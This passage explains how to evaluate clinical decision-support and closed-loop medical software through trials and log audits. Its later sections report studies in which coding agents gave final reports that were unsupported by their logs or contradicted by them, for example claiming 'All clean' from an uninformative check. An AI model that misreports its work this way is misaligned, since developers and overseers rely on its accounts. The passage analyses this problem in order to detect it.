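*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial, involving 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors, of software that uses the ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. In the alert group, the doctor received a report on the ECG and a warning if the risk was high. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, 3.6% of this group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group. If the groups were of equal size, there were about 56 fewer deaths in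 the alert group, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs. For these patients, the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the alert group with that in the control group, was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90).

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an alert for low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too small a share of its blood with each beat. At a hospital in Taipei, when an inpatient's ECG suggested an ejection fraction of 50% or less, the software showed an on-screen warning to the patient's doctor, who was not a cardiologist. The software also analysed the control patients' ECGs but showed their doctors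 no warning. Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the 6,840 patients in the alert group and 1.1% of the 6,791 controls (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). Mortality was 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17).

The alert group had only about 30 extra diagnoses, too few to affect mortality much when nearly 300 of its patients died. Even if each diagnosis had cut the patient's risk of dying within a month by 10 percentage points, only three more patients would have survived. Treatment for a weak heart may also take longer than 30 days to save lives. The mortality alert probably did better because it singled out patients who were likely to die soon, and their doctors could respond to whatever was wrong. That result needs repeating, because it comes from a single trial and its interval comes so close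 to zero.

The extra diagnoses in Taipei didn't come from extra testing. Doctors confirm a low ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and about 17% of patients in each group had one. Among the patients whom the software classed as high risk, 37% had a scan in the alert group and 43% in the control group, yet the scans found a low ejection fraction in 34.2% of those scanned in the alert group and 20.2% in the control group. Since all these patients were classed as high risk, doctors couldn't have used the warning alone to choose whom to scan. More of them saw a cardiologist in the alert group (29.3% against 23.5%), which might have improved the choice of patients to scan, but the researchers only looked at this after seeing the data.

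An alert can also help by bringing forward a treatment that the patient would get anyway. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial in 43,234 patients that tested an alert for heart attacks in which a blocked artery needs reopening at once. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to reopening the artery with a balloon was 82 minutes with the alert and 96 minutes without it (P = 0.002).

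Evidence for alerts about general deterioration is weaker. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of alerts and continuous monitoring outside intensive care. For alerts based on predictive models, the odds ratio for death compared with usual care was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.61 to 2.31. That range includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Estimates for simpler rule-based alerts and for continuous monitoring were also uncertain. The ECG mortality trial wasn't part of the main comparison.

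Yin and colleagues also warn against treating every transfer to intensive care as a failure. In the CONCERN trial, patients had more unexpected transfers with the warning system but a lower risk of death. Staff may have been moving patients who needed intensive care and would otherwise have stayed on the ward. Counting only transfers would have made the system look harmful.

### Whom to randomise

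The mortality and ejection fraction trials assigned individual patients, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups. Randomising individuals makes good use of the available patients, but doctors can apply what they learn from the alerts to patients in the control group, which is called contamination. Suppose an alert cuts mortality among flagged patients from 10% to 8%, but doctors who have seen several alerts also become quicker to spot trouble in control patients, whose mortality falls to 9%. The trial would then show a reduction of one percentage point, half the real benefit.

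Competition for care can cause the opposite error. If a cardiologist has time for ten consultations a day and more of them go to patients in the alert group, the control patients may get fewer than they would in a hospital without alerts. The trial then overestimates the alert's benefit, and part of the measured benefit disappears when the hospital introduces the alert for everyone.

Tsai and colleagues assigned patients to groups by medical record number, and in many cases set a number's group before any patient had received that number. This prevented doctors from choosing a patient's group, but a doctor who worked out the pattern could have predicted it. The analysis included only patients who had an ECG, so a doctor who liked the alert could have ordered more ECGs for patients in the alert group. The two groups were almost the same size, which suggests this rarely happened.

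A cluster-randomised trial reduces contamination by assigning whole wards, clinics or doctors. The disadvantage is that patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, because they share the same staff and often the same kinds of illness. Each additional patient therefore provides less new information. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

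Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 40 wards of 100 patients each and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,340 assigned individually. An analysis that ignored the wards would give a confidence interval that is much too narrow.

The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts used a stepped-wedge design. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes 45 wards that all began with the alert running but hidden. Every two months, staff on five more randomly chosen wards began to see the alerts, until every ward had them. The hidden period on each ward works like a silent trial, and the random order gives a fairer comparison than a simple before-and-after study.

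Calendar time is still a problem, because most of the data with visible alerts come from the later months. SCREEN started in October 2019, shortly before the covid-19 pandemic, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some of its wards were used for covid patients. Comparing all the periods with hidden alerts to all those with visible alerts would partly compare care before and during the pandemic. Researchers have to compare wards with hidden and visible alerts in the same months, which the staggered start makes possible.

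Yin and colleagues included SCREEN's results, published in 2025, in one of their additional analyses. This changed the odds ratio for death with rule-based alerts from 0.91 (95% credible interval 0.35 to 2.30) to 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41). The estimate is more precise and slightly more favourable, but even a trial planned for 65,250 patients couldn't establish whether rule-based alerts in general reduce deaths, because the alerts differ so much from one another.

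#### Patients who change groups

In the CoMET trial, some hospital beds had a display of the patient's predicted risk and others didn't. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display, presumably to help them. This can ruin the comparison, so Yin and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

Suppose 100 patients are in beds with the display and 100 are in beds without it, the display has no effect, and 10 patients in each group will die. Staff move ten of the sickest patients, including four who will die, from beds without the display to beds with it. If researchers count patients by their final bed, 14 of 110 die with the display (12.7%) and 6 of 90 without it (6.7%), so the display seems to nearly double mortality. Dropping patients from the analysis when they move, as CoMET did, still biases the comparison, because the group without the display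 loses four deaths from its count while the other group keeps all ten.

Analysing patients by the group they were originally assigned to (the intention-to-treat principle) correctly gives 10 deaths in each group. If the display had helped the ten patients who moved, their original group would have shared the benefit, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk. The result would still be a fair estimate of the effect of offering the display to some patients under those conditions.

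### Advice on insulin doses

A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that software is no worse than doctors. The researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept, and the software passes if the confidence interval excludes anything worse. A diluted difference is more dangerous in such a trial because it makes the software look good.

The review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* describes a 2020 trial by Nimri and colleagues. The trial, run at several centres, compared insulin doses adjusted using an AI-based decision support system with those adjusted by physicians in people with type 1 diabetes. Blood sugar was in the target range 50.2% of the time with the AI system and 51.6% with physicians alone. The trial also recorded severe adverse events and time with very low blood sugar.

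A small difference like this could mean that the software's advice is nearly as good as a physician's, or that physicians rejected most of the bad advice. Suppose that a system's doses would reduce time in range by 10 percentage points if physicians always followed them, but they follow only a random fifth. The trial would show an average loss of 2 points, well within a margin of, say, 5 points. At another hospital, where busy physicians accept nine-tenths of the advice, the loss would be 9 points. If physicians ignored all the advice, even very bad software would easily pass a large trial.

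A trial of advice therefore has to report how often doctors followed it. That figure also needs a control group, because doctors often do what the software would have suggested anyway, so the figure can mislead on its own. In the ejection fraction trial, doctors followed 37% of the warnings, if a scan after a warning counts as following it, but they scanned 43% of similar patients without any warning. To measure how much the advice changed treatment, researchers have to compare the doses patients received in both groups, as well as count the suggestions doctors accepted.

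### Choosing how many radiologists read a mammogram

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested software that made one narrow decision. Standard practice was for two radiologists to read every screening mammogram. ReachMD reports that in the trial's AI group, the software chose whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and also helped them find suspicious areas. Radiologists in both groups still decided whether a woman should come back for more tests.

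In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis. The main outcome is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a sensible outcome for deciding whether to use one reader, because the obvious danger is that one reader misses a cancer a second would have caught.

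HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and a simple calculation gives a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.19. The software narrowly passed, because the trial's margin for noninferiority was a 20% increase. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the confidence interval also includes an increase of almost 19%.

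Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms did not increase. In earlier analyses, radiologists had 44% less reading work and screening detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to women. Working back from the interval cancer rates gives about 6.4 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with double reading. That is 1.4 more cancers found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer between screenings. The next round would probably have found some of the remaining extra cancers anyway, and finding them earlier may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Following both groups through later rounds would help to tell these apart, because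 if AI only finds some cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds.

MASAI also tested two functions at once. The sorting function, which sent some mammograms to a single reader, could have made radiologists miss more cancers, while the detection support made them miss fewer. If the sorting lowered sensitivity by 3 percentage points and the detection support raised it by 10 (invented figures), the trial would show a gain of about 7. A screening programme that bought only the sorting function would lose 3 points.

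### Pumps that set the insulin dose

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts a pump. Many are hybrids, in which the software changes the background dose but users still have to enter their meals. Fully automated systems don't require users to enter meals.

The table gives results from three trials. The first two rows come from *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, which reports one trial at 32 centres in North America, Europe and New Zealand, with a different main outcome for each group of participants. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes the trial in young children, and *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes the one in adults on dialysis. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose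 over the previous two or three months.

| Participants | Control treatment | Duration | Main outcome | Difference with automation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 people with type 1 diabetes, HbA1c above 8% | Daily injections | 6 months | HbA1c | −0.7 percentage points (−1.1 to −0.3) |
| 142 people with type 1 diabetes, HbA1c of 8% or less | Daily injections | 6 months | Time below 70 mg/dL | −4.8 points (−6.4 to −3.1) |
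| 102 children aged 2 to 5 with type 1 diabetes | Pump or injections, with a glucose sensor | 13 weeks | Time in range | +12.4 points (9.5 to 15.3) |
| 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis | Usual insulin treatment | 20 days on each treatment | Time in range | +15.1 points (8.0 to 22.2) |

These effects are large compared with those of the alerts. The children's gain of 12.4 points is about three more hours a day in range. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22.1 points (17.1 to 27.2), or over five hours a day.

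The dialysis trial gave every participant both treatments, in random order. Each person acted as their own control, so the researchers could get a useful answer from only 26 people. This design works for glucose, which responds within hours and returns to its old pattern when the treatment stops, but it wouldn't work for an outcome such as death.

In the 32-centre trial, the automated group had a pump, a sensor and a control program, while the control group had injections, in some cases without a glucose sensor. The trial therefore shows what the whole package does for someone who currently injects, rather than the effect of the software alone. Someone who already has a pump and a sensor will probably gain less from switching on the automatic mode.

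#### Why time in range is the outcome

A controller is meant to keep a measurement steady, but the average can look acceptable even when the controller fails. A person whose glucose is 40 mg/dL for half the day and 200 for the other half averages 120, but is in serious danger and spends no time in the usual target range of 70 to 180. Time in range doesn't show how low glucose fell, since ten minutes at 65 and ten minutes at 35 count the same. Researchers therefore report time at very low levels and episodes of severe low blood sugar separately.

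A trial can also miss sensor errors if the same sensor guides the pump and measures the outcome. Suppose the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high and the controller aims for 110. When the sensor shows a steady 110, the person's real glucose is 90, but the trial records it as on target. An independent test such as HbA1c can reveal a lasting error, though it can't show brief drops in glucose.

In the dialysis trial, one person had an episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period, but while the software wasn't running. Analysing the event with the assigned treatment keeps the risk from such interruptions in the results. People who use the system at home will also have hours when a sensor fails, a battery runs out or the program switches back to manual control. If they have stopped checking their glucose because the pump normally does it, they may be in more danger during those hours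 than they were before they started using the system.

Manual takeovers count for the same reason. Suppose glucose is in range for 90% of the 20 hours a day that a controller runs, but only 30% of the other four hours. The overall figure is 80%, but a manufacturer who reported only those 20 hours could claim 90%. Software that handed over control more readily in difficult conditions would then have a better reported figure.

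Alarms can determine whether people keep using the device. A user whose pump wakes her three times a night may switch it off, even if it controls her glucose well. The equipment can also fail while the software is working properly. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a review of one system's trials, includes failures of the infusion set (the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) among the adverse events. Its pooled analysis records only whether a person had any adverse event, so skin irritation counts the same as dangerously low blood sugar. A hospital or patient deciding whether to use the device would need separate counts for each type of event.

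Serious harms are usually too rare for these trials to measure well. In the 32-centre trial, the rate of severe low blood sugar with automation was 1.82 per 100 patient-years. The automated groups had 129 people for six months, so that rate probably reflects a single event. One event in about 55 patient-years is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05 to 10 per 100 patient-years.

### Automatic control of blood pressure

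Many of the people in trials of automatic norepinephrine pumps resemble the patient in the running example, whose blood pressure falls after an operation. In *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) found six randomised trials with 215 adults in total. In each trial, clinicians adjusted the control patients' infusion rate by hand.

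| Year | Patients | Situation | Target or main measure | Observation period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 39 | Septic shock, reducing the drug | Time until the drug could stop | Until the drug stopped or the patient died |
| 2021 | 30 | Abdominal surgery | Time below 90% of the patient's usual pressure | The operation |
| 2021 | 38 | Abdominal or orthopaedic surgery, with automated fluids as well | Time below 90% of the patient's usual pressure | The operation |
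| 2022 | 37 | After heart surgery | Time below 65 mmHg, and time between 65 and 75 | 2 hours |
| 2024 | 53 | After high-risk abdominal surgery | Time between 80 and 90 mmHg | 2 hours |
| 2024 | 18 | Severe brain injury | Time within 5 mmHg of the patient's goal | 4 hours |

Patients under automatic control spent 33.9 percentage points more of their time in the target range (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 47.5), or about 41 minutes more over two hours. They spent 18.2 points less of their time with low blood pressure (7.5 to 29.0) and 10.0 points less with high blood pressure, though the interval for high pressure ran from a reduction of 22.0 to an increase of 2.1. The review describes these combined results as coming only from surgical patients, although the five trials include the one on brain injury.

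The time-in-range figure probably overstates the software's benefit. A nurse who wants to keep a patient above 65 mmHg may be content with 78, because the extra pressure gives her a safety margin while she looks after someone else, but the 2022 trial counts 78 as outside the target range. The controller aims for exactly the range the trial uses to define success. The reduction in low blood pressure is more convincing, because the nurse was trying to avoid that too.

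It is still unclear whether patients benefit. The relative risk of a major adverse event was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44, so automatic control could have prevented most of these events or more than tripled them. None of the trials found a significant difference in time in intensive care. In the septic shock trial, patients had a median of 3 days out of intensive care in the first 28 days with automation and 7 without it, but the trial had 39 patients and this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.74).

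Much larger trials could answer the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious complications from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 patients per group, roughly 30 times as many as in all six trials combined. Until then, the evidence supports using automatic control to keep blood pressure steady for a few hours under close supervision, but not leaving a pump in control for several days in intensive care.

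### Using the results at another hospital, or with a new version

Each of these trials compared one way of organising care with another, and the software was only part of the difference. The results from MASAI, for example, apply to a screening programme in which two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The software might still help radiologists there find suspicious areas, but MASAI didn't test that function separately.

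Staff influence the effect of decision support as much as the existing routine does. The ejection fraction trial included only patients whose doctors had agreed to take part. Those doctors were probably more interested in the alert than colleagues who refused, so the effect may be smaller in a hospital that introduces it for everyone. Yin and colleagues also point out that an algorithm's effect can depend on whether it sends a warning to a particular person or shows the risk on a dashboard for somebody to notice.

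Similar results from different places are therefore more useful than another large trial at the same hospital. Tsai and colleagues cite an earlier trial of an ECG alert in primary care, in which doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the alert and 1.6% without it. The setting differed from the Taipei wards, but the gain of about half a percentage point was similar. Together, the two results are good evidence that such alerts lead to more diagnoses, though they don't guarantee a similar gain at a third hospital.

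A new version of the software raises the same problem. SCREEN's results came out more than five years after the trial started. Its alert uses a simple clinical score, which is easy to keep unchanged, but a company that updates a machine-learning model every year could have released five new versions in that time.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. If the company only moved the warning to a different part of the screen, an accuracy study remains valid, but doctors may respond to the warning more or less often. If the company retrained the model without changing the screen, the hospital needs to check accuracy again, which it can do without showing doctors the new model's output. For an insulin or norepinephrine pump, even a small change in sensor delay or in the strength of each correction requires repeating the dynamic tests before the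 new version is used on patients.

A hospital could also randomise which wards receive an update first, with the others following a few months later. This costs little more than a normal rollout if the hospital already records the outcomes, and it would show whether staff respond differently to the new version. Detecting rare harms would still require data from many hospitals. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a staggered trial across several hospitals in South Korea. If the developer updates the model during such a trial, the researchers will have to record which version each ward was using to know which software their result describes.

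## Comparisons of logs with what was actually done

To find out whether an action helped, researchers need to know when it took place. Most rely on a log or a medical record, which may list an action that someone only suggested, ordered or attempted. These errors are hard to notice because the entry looks the same whether or not the action happened.

### How a request becomes a recorded action

Software often writes a log entry when it sends a request, because it already has the details of the patient, drug and new dose. Confirmation that the request was carried out comes later, if at all, and often in a different system. Suppose the norepinephrine controller writes "rate changed to 6" as it sends the command, but the pump doesn't carry it out because someone has locked its controls. Unless something corrects the entry, the log will show a dose increase that never happened.

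The same mistake can happen at every step between the proposal and the patient. A hospital may count a click on "accept" as an order, an order as a delivered drug, or a command to a device as a change in the device. Software agents also write accounts of their own work, and people may read those accounts instead of checking what the agents did.

A well-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, not whether it was open. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread the state of the plant and cut back the emergency cooling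 water, and part of the reactor core melted.

The operators did have other evidence that steam was escaping, because the pipe beyond the valve was hot. But the valve had leaked before the accident, so they were used to high temperature readings there. US regulators later required plants to install instruments that directly show the position of such valves.

### From a click to a prescription

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert in 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and offered ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test. Clicking "accept" only put these orders in a basket, where the doctor could sign them, leave them pending or cancel them.

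The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors put the blood test in the basket 28.2% of the time (about 350 orders) and signed 32.5% of those orders (about 114). Counting every order in a basket as a test would have overestimated the number of tests about threefold. For drugs, doctors signed between 12% and 38.8% of orders, depending on the drug and whether the patient was already taking it.

Even a signed order doesn't show that the patient took the drug. Samal and colleagues reviewed eight prescriptions that doctors later cancelled as errors. In four cases, the patient pointed out the mistake. One patient saw losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a list of current medicines and wrote to the doctor that they had never taken it.

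Counting signed orders can also underestimate the alert's effect. Some doctors overrode the alert but typed a comment such as "done", or explained that they were starting the drug at a low dose. Others wrote the order elsewhere in the record system. Doctors signed orders in line with the recommendations in 49.9% of cases with the alert and 34.6% without it. Counting clicks could not have revealed this difference, because it depends on a comparison with the trial's control group.

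Some systems don't require doctors to respond to alerts. At Heidelberg University Hospital, doctors had to open a separate window to see alerts about their prescriptions, and the software didn't record whether they had looked. Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues (2024), in *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*, therefore inferred the doctors' responses from the prescriptions. If an alert disappeared while the prescription continued, for example because a doctor lowered the dose, they took this as a sign of acceptance. This happened with 56.1% of 11,428 alerts.

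But a doctor who never opened the window might have lowered the dose because the patient felt sick. Bittmann and colleagues had no control group, so they couldn't tell how often this happened, and they warn that their method may overestimate acceptance. They also didn't check which drugs patients received. Many duplicate prescription alerts involved drugs that nurses could give if needed, so some patients may never have received both.

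Database labels can be misleading too. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* (Kirkendall, Ni and colleagues, 2019) describes a column called "Shown_to_User" that held a setting for whether an alert should appear, not a record of whether anyone saw it. When the researchers triggered the alert in a test copy of the system, the column still read "false". Earlier studies that used this column may therefore have been wrong.

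### From a prescription to the patient

In intensive care, where doses change quickly, the drugs a patient receives can differ greatly from those ordered. Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, compared the pumps at children's bedsides with the hospital's electronic record. A researcher made 110 observations of 27 children on ventilators, noting which drugs were running and at what dose. The team matched these observations to the nearest entries in two tables, one of orders and one of administrations. Nurses fill the administrations table by scanning a drug when they give it or change its dose.

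| | Orders | Administrations |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement per patient | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Errors found | 208 | 199 |
| Drug running but not recorded, or recorded but not running | 111 | 175 |
| Wrong dose recorded | 97 | 24 |

The order and administration tables had almost the same overall agreement, but their errors differed. About half of the errors in the order table were wrong doses, while those in the administration table were mostly missing or outdated drug entries. Ventilator records were much more accurate, with the recorded mode matching the mode at the bedside in 95.5% of observations.

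Pham and colleagues think that delays in record-keeping explain most of the differences, so the differences don't mean that most of the children received the wrong drugs. When a child's blood pressure falls, a doctor may ask the nurse for more norepinephrine and enter the order later. Nurses often scan a continuous infusion when they start it and not again until they replace the bag, so a change in between may leave no entry.

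The team's matching method probably also added errors. They compared each observation with the nearest entry in time, up to 24 hours before or after. Suppose an accurate record shows a dose of 4 from 07:00 and a dose of 6 from 11:00. A researcher who checks the pump at 10:45 sees 4, but the nearest entry is the 11:00 one, so the team would count an error where there was none.

The study covered one hospital in the daytime for less than a month, so records at other hospitals may be much better or worse. Still, the median error rate for norepinephrine was 100% in both tables. Researchers who want to use such tables to judge a dosing rule for that drug should first compare them with the pumps.

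#### Wrong doses and wrong paperwork

Pump data can help to separate a treatment error from a documentation error. Kirkendall and colleagues combine pump data with the doctor's order and the nurse's record. In the running example, the three sources might disagree as follows (doses in micrograms a minute):

| Doctor's order | Nurse's record | Pump | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | The patient is receiving too little |
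| 6 | 4 | 6 | The dose is right and the nurse's record is wrong |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | A doctor asked for the increase but hasn't entered it, or nobody authorised it |

Comparing just the first two columns would miss the only case in which the patient is certainly receiving less than the doctor ordered, and would raise a false alarm about the second case.

For cases like the third, Kirkendall and colleagues' software waits 30 minutes for the doctor to enter the order before it reports a possible error. This avoids many false alarms, but a patient could receive a wrong dose for half an hour before the software reports it.

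Pump data can also be misleading. Nurses often run a pump fast briefly to fill the tubing before connecting it to the patient, which looks like an overdose in the log. In a sample of 8,000 pump records from newborn intensive care, only 68% had both a valid patient number and a valid drug name. The rest are hard to link to an order, especially if several patients are receiving the same drug.

Stored orders can also change after the event. In one of the hospital's databases, a modified dose replaced the original, so a later report showed the new dose as if the doctor had ordered it from the start. A silent trial would have used the original dose, because it reads the orders live.

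### When the log lists someone else's actions

Software agents should be easier to check than hospital staff because a program can log each of their actions, but the log may also include actions the agent didn't take. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited HAL, a public leaderboard of agents. In one of HAL's tests, agents change flight reservations for a simulated customer. To grade an attempt, the test software resets the database, performs the correct actions itself and compares the result with the agent's. It adds its own actions to the same list as the agent's, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions.

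Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete correct sequence. A new agent trained on these records would partly be learning from the answer key. The extra actions also made some records inconsistent with their own scores. For tasks with at least two reference actions, repeating the stored actions reproduced the score in 70% of records, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

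The HAL leaderboard also made the opposite error, recording ungraded attempts as failures when it should have recorded them as unknown. A general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only 51% of its attempts were graded, compared with 98% for an agent designed for the test. When Liu graded the rest, the general-purpose agent's accuracy on tasks involving the database rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap between the two agents.

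HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks. In early November 2026 the archived records still contained the grader's actions, so people who download them without reading the notes can repeat the mistake.

### When the agent reports on its own work

When a coding agent finishes writing and testing a program, it sends the developer a final message summarizing its work, which many developers read instead of the log. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls. For the 5,115 sessions with suitable data, they split the agent's final message into claims and matched each claim to an action in the log. The messages mentioned about one in eleven actions.

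This figure makes the summaries seem worse than they are. Each claim could match only one action, so "I ran the tests" would cover a single test run even if the agent had run them 12 times. Sessions averaged about 65 tool calls and the final messages contained fewer than four claims, so even an honest message would usually leave out most of the log. The final message may also describe only the last of several jobs. Still, the result means an evaluator can't use the summary to reconstruct what the agent did.

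Whether the claims were true is a more important question, and the study couldn't answer it. Simple rules settled some of the claims, and a language model judged the rest. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of its claims themselves:

| | Model: supported by the log | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Researchers: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the researchers agreed on only 55 of the 99 claims. The model accepted 66, and the researchers rejected more than half of those. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion about how often the agents' claims were false. The researchers' verdicts can't be used to estimate that rate either, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to include each type of verdict from the model and left out claims that the rules had settled. The failed check still shows that a language model can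 accept far too many claims when it checks another model's report.

In the study, it was also true that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the log. This is similar to the confusion between proposals and actions. A developer who has read the plan may find such a message especially convincing because it describes what she expected to happen.

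False reports can also start from something the agent really did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to look for mistakes in code and kept only one line of the output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent told the user, "All clean," but the line shows only that the check finished and changed nothing. The program may still have found mistakes. Another agent tested part of a plugin with a simulated connection and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin froze the next time the user tried it.

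Reports of failure may be more reliable than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build or modify other agents. When they built or improved one, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. When they modified an existing agent, 13 of the 33 agents they delivered made at least one claim that was contradicted by the logs, the final state of the system or the agent's own output.

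#### Checking the database instead

The most direct way to avoid these problems is to check what changed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and several universities, does this with a test called Thinkingbox. The test gives agents 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and then checks the database. An agent can take any valid route to the right result, but it fails if a required change is missing or wrong, or if it made a change it shouldn't have, such as altering another customer's order while issuing a correct refund.

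Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database. A log of successful tool calls would have made these attempts look complete.

Li and colleagues also repeated each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but every time on only 10.9%. A company that checked the database after one successful refund would know that the refund was correct, but would have little evidence about whether the next one would be.

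The test databases have 72 to 231 rows, so checking them for unwanted changes is practical. In a real company's database, other people make changes at the same time, and a checker has to separate the agent's changes from theirs.

### How misrecorded actions change the results

In an invented example, software proposes a drug for 100 patients. Doctors give it to the 60 sickest, and it raises their chance of recovery from 25% to 55%. Of the 40 who don't receive it, 80% recover.

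| | Patients | Received the drug | Recovered | Would have recovered with no proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 60 | Yes | 33 | 15 |
| Less sick | 40 | No | 32 | 32 |
| All | 100 | | 65 | 47 |

An analyst's log lists all 100 of the software's drug proposals as treatments. She compares these patients with 100 similar ones for whom the software proposed nothing and who didn't receive the drug. Recovery is 65% in the first group and 47% in the second, so she reports that the drug raises recovery by 18 percentage points. But this difference is the effect of proposing the drug, not of receiving it.

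Another analyst has accurate records of who received the drug. Among the 100 patients with a proposal, he compares the 60 who had the drug with the 40 who didn't. Recovery is 55% among the treated and 80% among the untreated, so the drug appears to lower recovery by 25 percentage points. His answer is much worse than hers despite his better records, because the doctors treated the sickest patients.

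Analysts can combine the two kinds of information to find that the drug's real effect on the 60 patients who received it is an increase of 30 points. If the proposals helped only through the drug, the whole 18-point gain came from 60% of the patients, and 18/0.6 = 30.

This calculation requires a similar comparison group, for example because the hospital chose at random which patients would have proposals. It also assumes that a proposal doesn't affect patients who don't receive the drug. If the proposals made nurses watch the other 40 patients more closely and four more of them recovered, the overall gain would be 22 points and the calculation would put the drug's effect at about 37 points.

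These figures don't show what would happen if the software gave the drug to everyone, because the 40 less sick patients never received it. If all of them recovered with it, automatic treatment would raise the overall recovery rate by 26 points compared with no proposals. If side effects reduced their recovery rate to 60%, the gain would be only 10 points, and the hospital would do better to let the doctors keep choosing.

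Even random mistakes in the records can make a drug look less effective than it is. Suppose that the treated and untreated patients are equally ill, half receive the drug, and recovery is 55% with it and 25% without. If 10% of the entries in each group record the treatment wrongly, recovery appears to be 52% among patients recorded as treated and 28% among the others. The apparent benefit falls from 30 points to 24. Recording more patients in the same way wouldn't help, but a bedside check of a small sample could reveal the error rate and allow the analyst to correct the result.

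### Estimating results when the real action is unknown

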